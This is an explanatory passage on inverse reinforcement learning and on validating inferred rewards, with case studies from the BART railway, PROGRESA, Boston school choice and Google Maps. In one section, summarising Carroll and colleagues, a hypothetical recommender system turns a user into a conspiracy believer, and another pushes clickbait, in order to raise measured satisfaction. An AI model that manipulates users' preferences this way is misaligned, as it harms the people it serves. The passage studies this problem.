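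The observer can learn more from a softmax chooser whose estimates of her rewards become accurate over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that averaging all her choices eventually gives the right rewards for one-off choices, if the observer knows her temperature and the sum of the rewards. Suppose the true advantage of driving is 1. She drives on half of the first 100 mornings, before she learns this, and on 73% of mornings after that. The observer would infer an advantage of 0.88 after 1,000 mornings and 0.99 after 10,000. Discarding the early mornings would make the estimate accurate sooner, but only if the observer knows when the chooser finished learning.

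### When the observer's system changes the rewards

Recommender systems and chatbots infer what people want and then act on it, which can change what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. It adds to the usual states and actions a variable θ, the person's cognitive state, which determines her current reward function R_θ. The next value of θ can depend on what the system does:

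p(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

A system influences a person if her reward functions change differently from how they would have if it had done nothing. Measuring influence therefore requires estimating what would have happened without the system, for example by observing a group of people who don't use it.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he initially rates at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates them at +100. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0. A system that maximises his satisfaction as he experiences it will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. They also prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If people are more satisfied on average after the change than they could ever be without it, a system that plans far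 enough ahead will cause it.

A shorter planning horizon doesn't always help. Clickbait can raise a user's satisfaction now but reduce her trust later, so a system that optimizes only the next step will recommend it, while one that plans further ahead will not.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that such a system could have:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
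| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores earlier wishes, so any influence that the person ends up approving of is allowed |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the system | Can't help her improve on that path, and can still cause unwanted influence |
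| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves her development unchanged | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every reward function she could have, each of which must rate the result at least as good as inaction | May allow only inaction |

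A system that judges everything by a person's initial wishes can still have a reason to influence her. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants to become a poet, but will hate being one if he succeeds. A system that follows his initial wishes will encourage him to become a poet and then keep him one, even though his later judgement is that this makes him worse off by 10 per step.

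Down-weighting old data doesn't avoid this choice of objective. Son and colleagues say that their method privileges present preferences, and that future users will have a chatbot trained on their past preferences. Retraining on new data may not help either, because Bob would now honestly ask for more conspiracy theories.

The eight objections rest on small invented examples, which prove that each objective can fail but not how often. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system already knows every reward function and how each action changes it. Real systems would have to infer both from ambiguous behaviour.

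Even complete knowledge wouldn't determine which objective is right. Suppose a pupil hates reading, and a tutoring program makes her read until she loves it. Her rewards could be the same as Bob's, −100 at first and +100 afterwards, yet many people would approve of the tutoring and object to what happened to Bob.

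## Testing an inferred reward on a change it has not seen

Every reward function in the identified set fits past behaviour equally well, so a good fit is no evidence that an analyst has found the right one. A more informative test is to predict, without using the outcome, what people will do after their circumstances change. Researchers can compare the inferred reward with the true one when the people are simulated, like the firms in Chen and colleagues' games, but with real people they can compare only predicted and actual behaviour.

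Some changes test an inferred reward much better than others. The table shows how often the commuter would drive on full-tank mornings under her true rewards and under the logarithmic rewards, which fit her past behaviour just as well.

| Next month | True rewards | Logarithmic rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 60% | 60% |
| Her employer pays her 1, in units of reward, for each train journey | 37% | 37% |
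| Her employer fills the tank every night | 73% | 60% |

Checking next month's choices under the same conditions can show that her behaviour has changed, or that the analyst has mistaken noise for a pattern. The payment also tests whether she chooses by softmax with the assumed temperature. But her response to a payment of known size is identifiable, so both reward functions predict the same response. Only the fuel service can show which one is wrong. Before running a test, an analyst should therefore check that some very different members of the identified set predict different outcomes. If the new setting is almost the same as the old one, their predictions may be too close to tell apart.

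### The San Francisco railway

The best-known test of this kind concerns Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), an electric railway that opened around San Francisco in the 1970s. McFadden recalls in Access Magazine (2002) that he wanted to know whether his softmax model could predict demand for a form of transport that didn't exist yet. His team surveyed travellers before BART was running and interviewed them again in 1975. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden reports that his team forecast 6.3% and that the actual share was 6.2%.

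Past choices couldn't show directly how much people would like BART, so the model described each way of getting to work by features such as cost, walking time and waiting time. It inferred the value of each feature from how people chose between cars and buses. A minute of walking, for example, counted about 2.7 times as much as a minute on a bus.

Kenneth Train's *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (1977) reports a much less accurate forecast from the same project. Train fitted the model to 771 workers surveyed before BART opened and applied it to a sample taken afterwards. The table gives percentages of workers, first for all the options and then without walking to a BART station.

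| Way of getting to work | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, no walking to BART | Actual, no walking to BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Carpool | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART, walking to the station | 7.5 | 0.6 | – | – |
| BART, by bus or car to the station | 4.8 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

With all the options included, the model predicted that 12.3% of workers would use BART, and 6.8% did. It predicted that about 48 of the roughly 635 workers in the later sample would walk to a station, but only four did. Kenneth Train then removed those four people and the option they had chosen, and recalculated the shares.

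The recalculated shares match the ones McFadden published for every form of transport. The researchers therefore appear to have reached the 6.3% prediction by removing the model's largest error, which they could only have identified after BART opened. The prediction's closeness to the actual share is also partly luck, because a sample of this size has a standard error of about one percentage point. McFadden says his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", since it had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport.

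Kenneth Train looked for the cause of the errors. Softmax can exaggerate the appeal of a new option that resembles an old one, as with the red and blue buses. But two models without this flaw still overpredicted the use of public transport, by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for softmax. He found better evidence that walking to BART had some drawback that walking to a bus did not. No survey from before the opening could have revealed this. The data on walking times were probably wrong too. The researchers had derived the later times from a plan of the 1980 network that included unbuilt bus lines, so walks to the bus looked too short. A failed prediction can therefore come from wrong rewards, a wrong behavioural model or wrong inputs, and finding out which takes further work.

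### A school subsidy in Mexico

In 1997 Mexico began the PROGRESA programme, which paid poor rural families if their children attended school regularly. For an evaluation, 320 randomly chosen villages received the payments and 186 others did not. Todd and Wolpin used this experiment to test a model of how parents decide about births, schooling and child labour (*Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, 2003). They fitted the model only to families who had received no payments, then predicted the payments' effects. The final version of the paper appeared in 2006 as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*; the figures here are from the 2003 working paper.

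School was already free, so the researchers couldn't observe how families responded to its price. They used children's wages instead. Suppose that 60% of children who could earn 100 pesos a week attend school, compared with 70% of those who could earn 70 pesos. A subsidy of 30 pesos should then raise attendance in the first group to 70%, because a family that chooses school would give up only 70 pesos. This reasoning assumes that the two groups of parents value school equally, and that a peso of subsidy is worth as much to them as a peso of wages.

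For children aged 12 to 15 in the villages that received payments, the model's predictions were within one percentage point of actual attendance, which was about 75% for girls and 77% for boys. Most of these children would have attended anyway, so this is a weaker test than predicting the effect of the payments. Using the 1997 data on these villages, the model predicted an increase of 10.1 percentage points for girls, and the measured increase was between 7.9 and 10.3 points, depending on the method of comparison. For boys, the model predicted an effect of similar size, but the measured effect was smaller and usually not statistically significant.

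The test covered only families without land. Among all families, the measured effects for boys were about as large as those for girls, so the error for boys may be partly due to chance. The model also overpredicted attendance by 7 to 8 points among children who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age, though the experiment measured the effect on this group imprecisely.

A subsidy is a payment of known size, like the employer's payment for train journeys. The result for girls is good evidence that the model converted wages into rewards correctly, but a subsidy does little to test the assumptions used to fix the parts of the reward function that observed choices don't determine.

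Todd and Wolpin then compared untried policies. They predicted that paying only for sixth grade and above, with larger payments and the same total cost, would increase the programme's effect on years of schooling by about a quarter. Some of the children this policy would target belong to the group whose attendance the model predicted worst.

A national programme could also make child labour scarcer and raise children's wages, which would draw some of them back to work. If wages rose by 25%, the predicted gain in schooling would shrink to 85% of its original size for girls and 69% for boys. The experiment gave little information about this effect, because wages may take years to adjust.

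### Forecasts that did less well

Todd and Wolpin consider a model's good fit to the data used to develop it weak evidence, because researchers commonly revise a model until it fits. They describe two earlier studies that tested models on later data. Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise predicted how many workers would leave a firm after it offered older employees a bonus to retire, and their model of preferences predicted this better than a purely statistical one. Michael Keane and Wolpin predicted young men's later careers. Their model was more accurate than a statistical one for white-collar jobs but less accurate for blue-collar jobs.

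Researchers who hold back the outcome can still try several models and report the one that matches it. To prevent this, in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, Pathak and Shi (2018) published their predictions before Boston changed which schools each family could apply to. For a typical applicant to the earlier of two kindergarten grades, the reform removed 16 options, added three and left nine. Families rank the schools they want, and the assignment method gives them no reason to misstate their preferences.

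The researchers compared softmax models with a simple rule that needed no estimation, in which families prefer schools with better test results and, among similar schools, the nearest one. For one of the two grades, the simple rule did as well as the softmax models, mainly because the researchers had wrongly predicted who would apply. When they used the actual applicants' characteristics, the softmax models did better than the simple rule in both grades. Refitting the models to choices made after the reform didn't significantly improve their accuracy, which suggests that preferences had stayed much the same.

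Someone who compared only the predicted and actual outcomes might have blamed the inferred preferences for an error about the population's composition. Pathak and Shi therefore recommend repeating a prediction with a range of assumptions about such inputs. They also cite a clearer failure from a 2006 study by Craig Peters, in which simulations of airline mergers did not accurately predict post-merger ticket prices.

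### Routes on Google Maps

A reward function can be useful even if nobody has shown that it is the right one. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million trips, using a 360-million-parameter model with a separate parameter for every stretch of road. The existing method chose routes by travel time, with hand-set penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Its suggested route exactly matched the one taken on 42.8% of car trips, compared with 49.6% using the inferred rewards, a relative improvement of 16%. For scooters and other two-wheelers, tested in fewer places, the relative improvement was 24%.

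Learning a reward had a practical advantage over copying drivers' choices because the rewards of the roads stay the same when someone enters a new destination. The company can calculate them once and use them to search for the best route to anywhere.

But the researchers trained and tested the model on different dates within the same two weeks, so the test showed that the model could predict new trips on the same roads under much the same conditions. The drivers were also using the app's navigation, so some of them probably took a route because the app suggested it.

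Good predictions weren't enough even to identify the behavioural model. The researchers compared three rules for how drivers choose a turn in nine metropolitan areas. In the first, drivers consider only the best route that begins with the turn. In the second, they consider every such route, and in the third, they consider every route for the first few steps and only the best one after that. The largest models using these rules matched 49.9%, 50.1% and 50.3% of car trips.

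Some of the inferred rewards are clearly not preferences. In Nottingham, the map treated a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate is never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for that stretch, which cancelled the error. If someone corrected the map but kept the learned reward, the model would overrate the road. The inferred rewards also worked less well outside the region they came from. Barnes and colleagues attribute this to local preferences, but local map errors would have the same effect. They acknowledge that many reward functions produce the same routes, and that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

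A lower speed limit would test these rewards better than a road closure, because people's response to losing a road is already identifiable as long as the remaining roads lead where they did before. Drivers may use a road because it is fast, or for some other reason that the model captures in a number specific to that road. The same trips could fit both explanations, but a lower limit would make the road much less attractive only if drivers chose it for its speed.

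### When tastes change during the test

Even a well-chosen test can support the wrong reward function if tastes change at the same time. Suppose the employer starts filling the commuter's tank every night, and in the same month driving becomes worth 0.59 less to her. Driving now has an advantage of 1 − 0.59 = 0.41, so she drives on 60% of mornings. The logarithmic rewards predicted 60%, while her true rewards from before her tastes changed predicted 73%.

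As with the bridge toll, a comparison group can reveal a change in taste that has another cause, but not one that the service itself causes. If similar commuters who don't get the fuel service also lose some of their taste for driving, the share of full-tank mornings on which they drive falls from 60% to 46%. The Mexican villages without payments served as this kind of comparison group.

### What a careful report contains

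Suppose the employer has 100 employees like the commuter and wants to know how many parking spaces they will need once the fuel service starts. The analyst has a year of daily records for each employee, all from before the service starts. The report should first describe these data and the behavioural model, which here is softmax choice with a temperature of €1 and a discount factor of 0.9. It should also say where those two numbers came from.

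Next, it should give predictions for the extremes of the identified set. Before the service, the log odds of driving on a full tank were 0.41. With the service, they will be 0.41 plus 0.45 for each euro by which employees value a full tank above a low one. Their past choices don't reveal that value, so the data alone allow any number of drivers from 0 to 100. If the analyst has outside evidence that a full tank is worth between €0 and €2 more than a low one, the range narrows:

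| Assumptions | Predicted number of drivers |
|---|---|
| Temperature €1, discount factor 0.9 | 60 to 79 |
| Temperature €1, discount factor 0.8 | 60 to 77 |
| Temperature €0.50, discount factor 0.9 | 60 to 90 |
| Temperature €2, discount factor 0.9 | 60 to 70 |

The employer can rely on needing at least 60 spaces, because that is the minimum in every row. Whether 80 would be enough depends on the temperature, so the analyst should measure the temperature next and worry less about the discount factor. All these ranges depend on the €2 limit, which the table does not test.

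The report should also give separate estimates for different periods and groups. If employees drove on 66% of full-tank mornings in the first half of the year and 54% in the second, the average of 60% is a poor guide to the future. With 54% as the starting point, the range in the top row becomes 54 to 74, so 60 drivers are no longer guaranteed. Half-year estimates can still miss a change that reversed within a few months, and group estimates can miss differences within a group. If the employer is about to hire new staff, the analyst should also vary the assumed mix of employees.

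Finally, the report should state under which other changes its conclusions would still hold. The same data and model can predict the response to a €1 payment for taking the train, without the limit of €2, if the temperature is right. They can't predict what would happen if every employer in the city offered free fuel, because the extra traffic might discourage people from driving, and the records don't show how much these employees dislike traffic.
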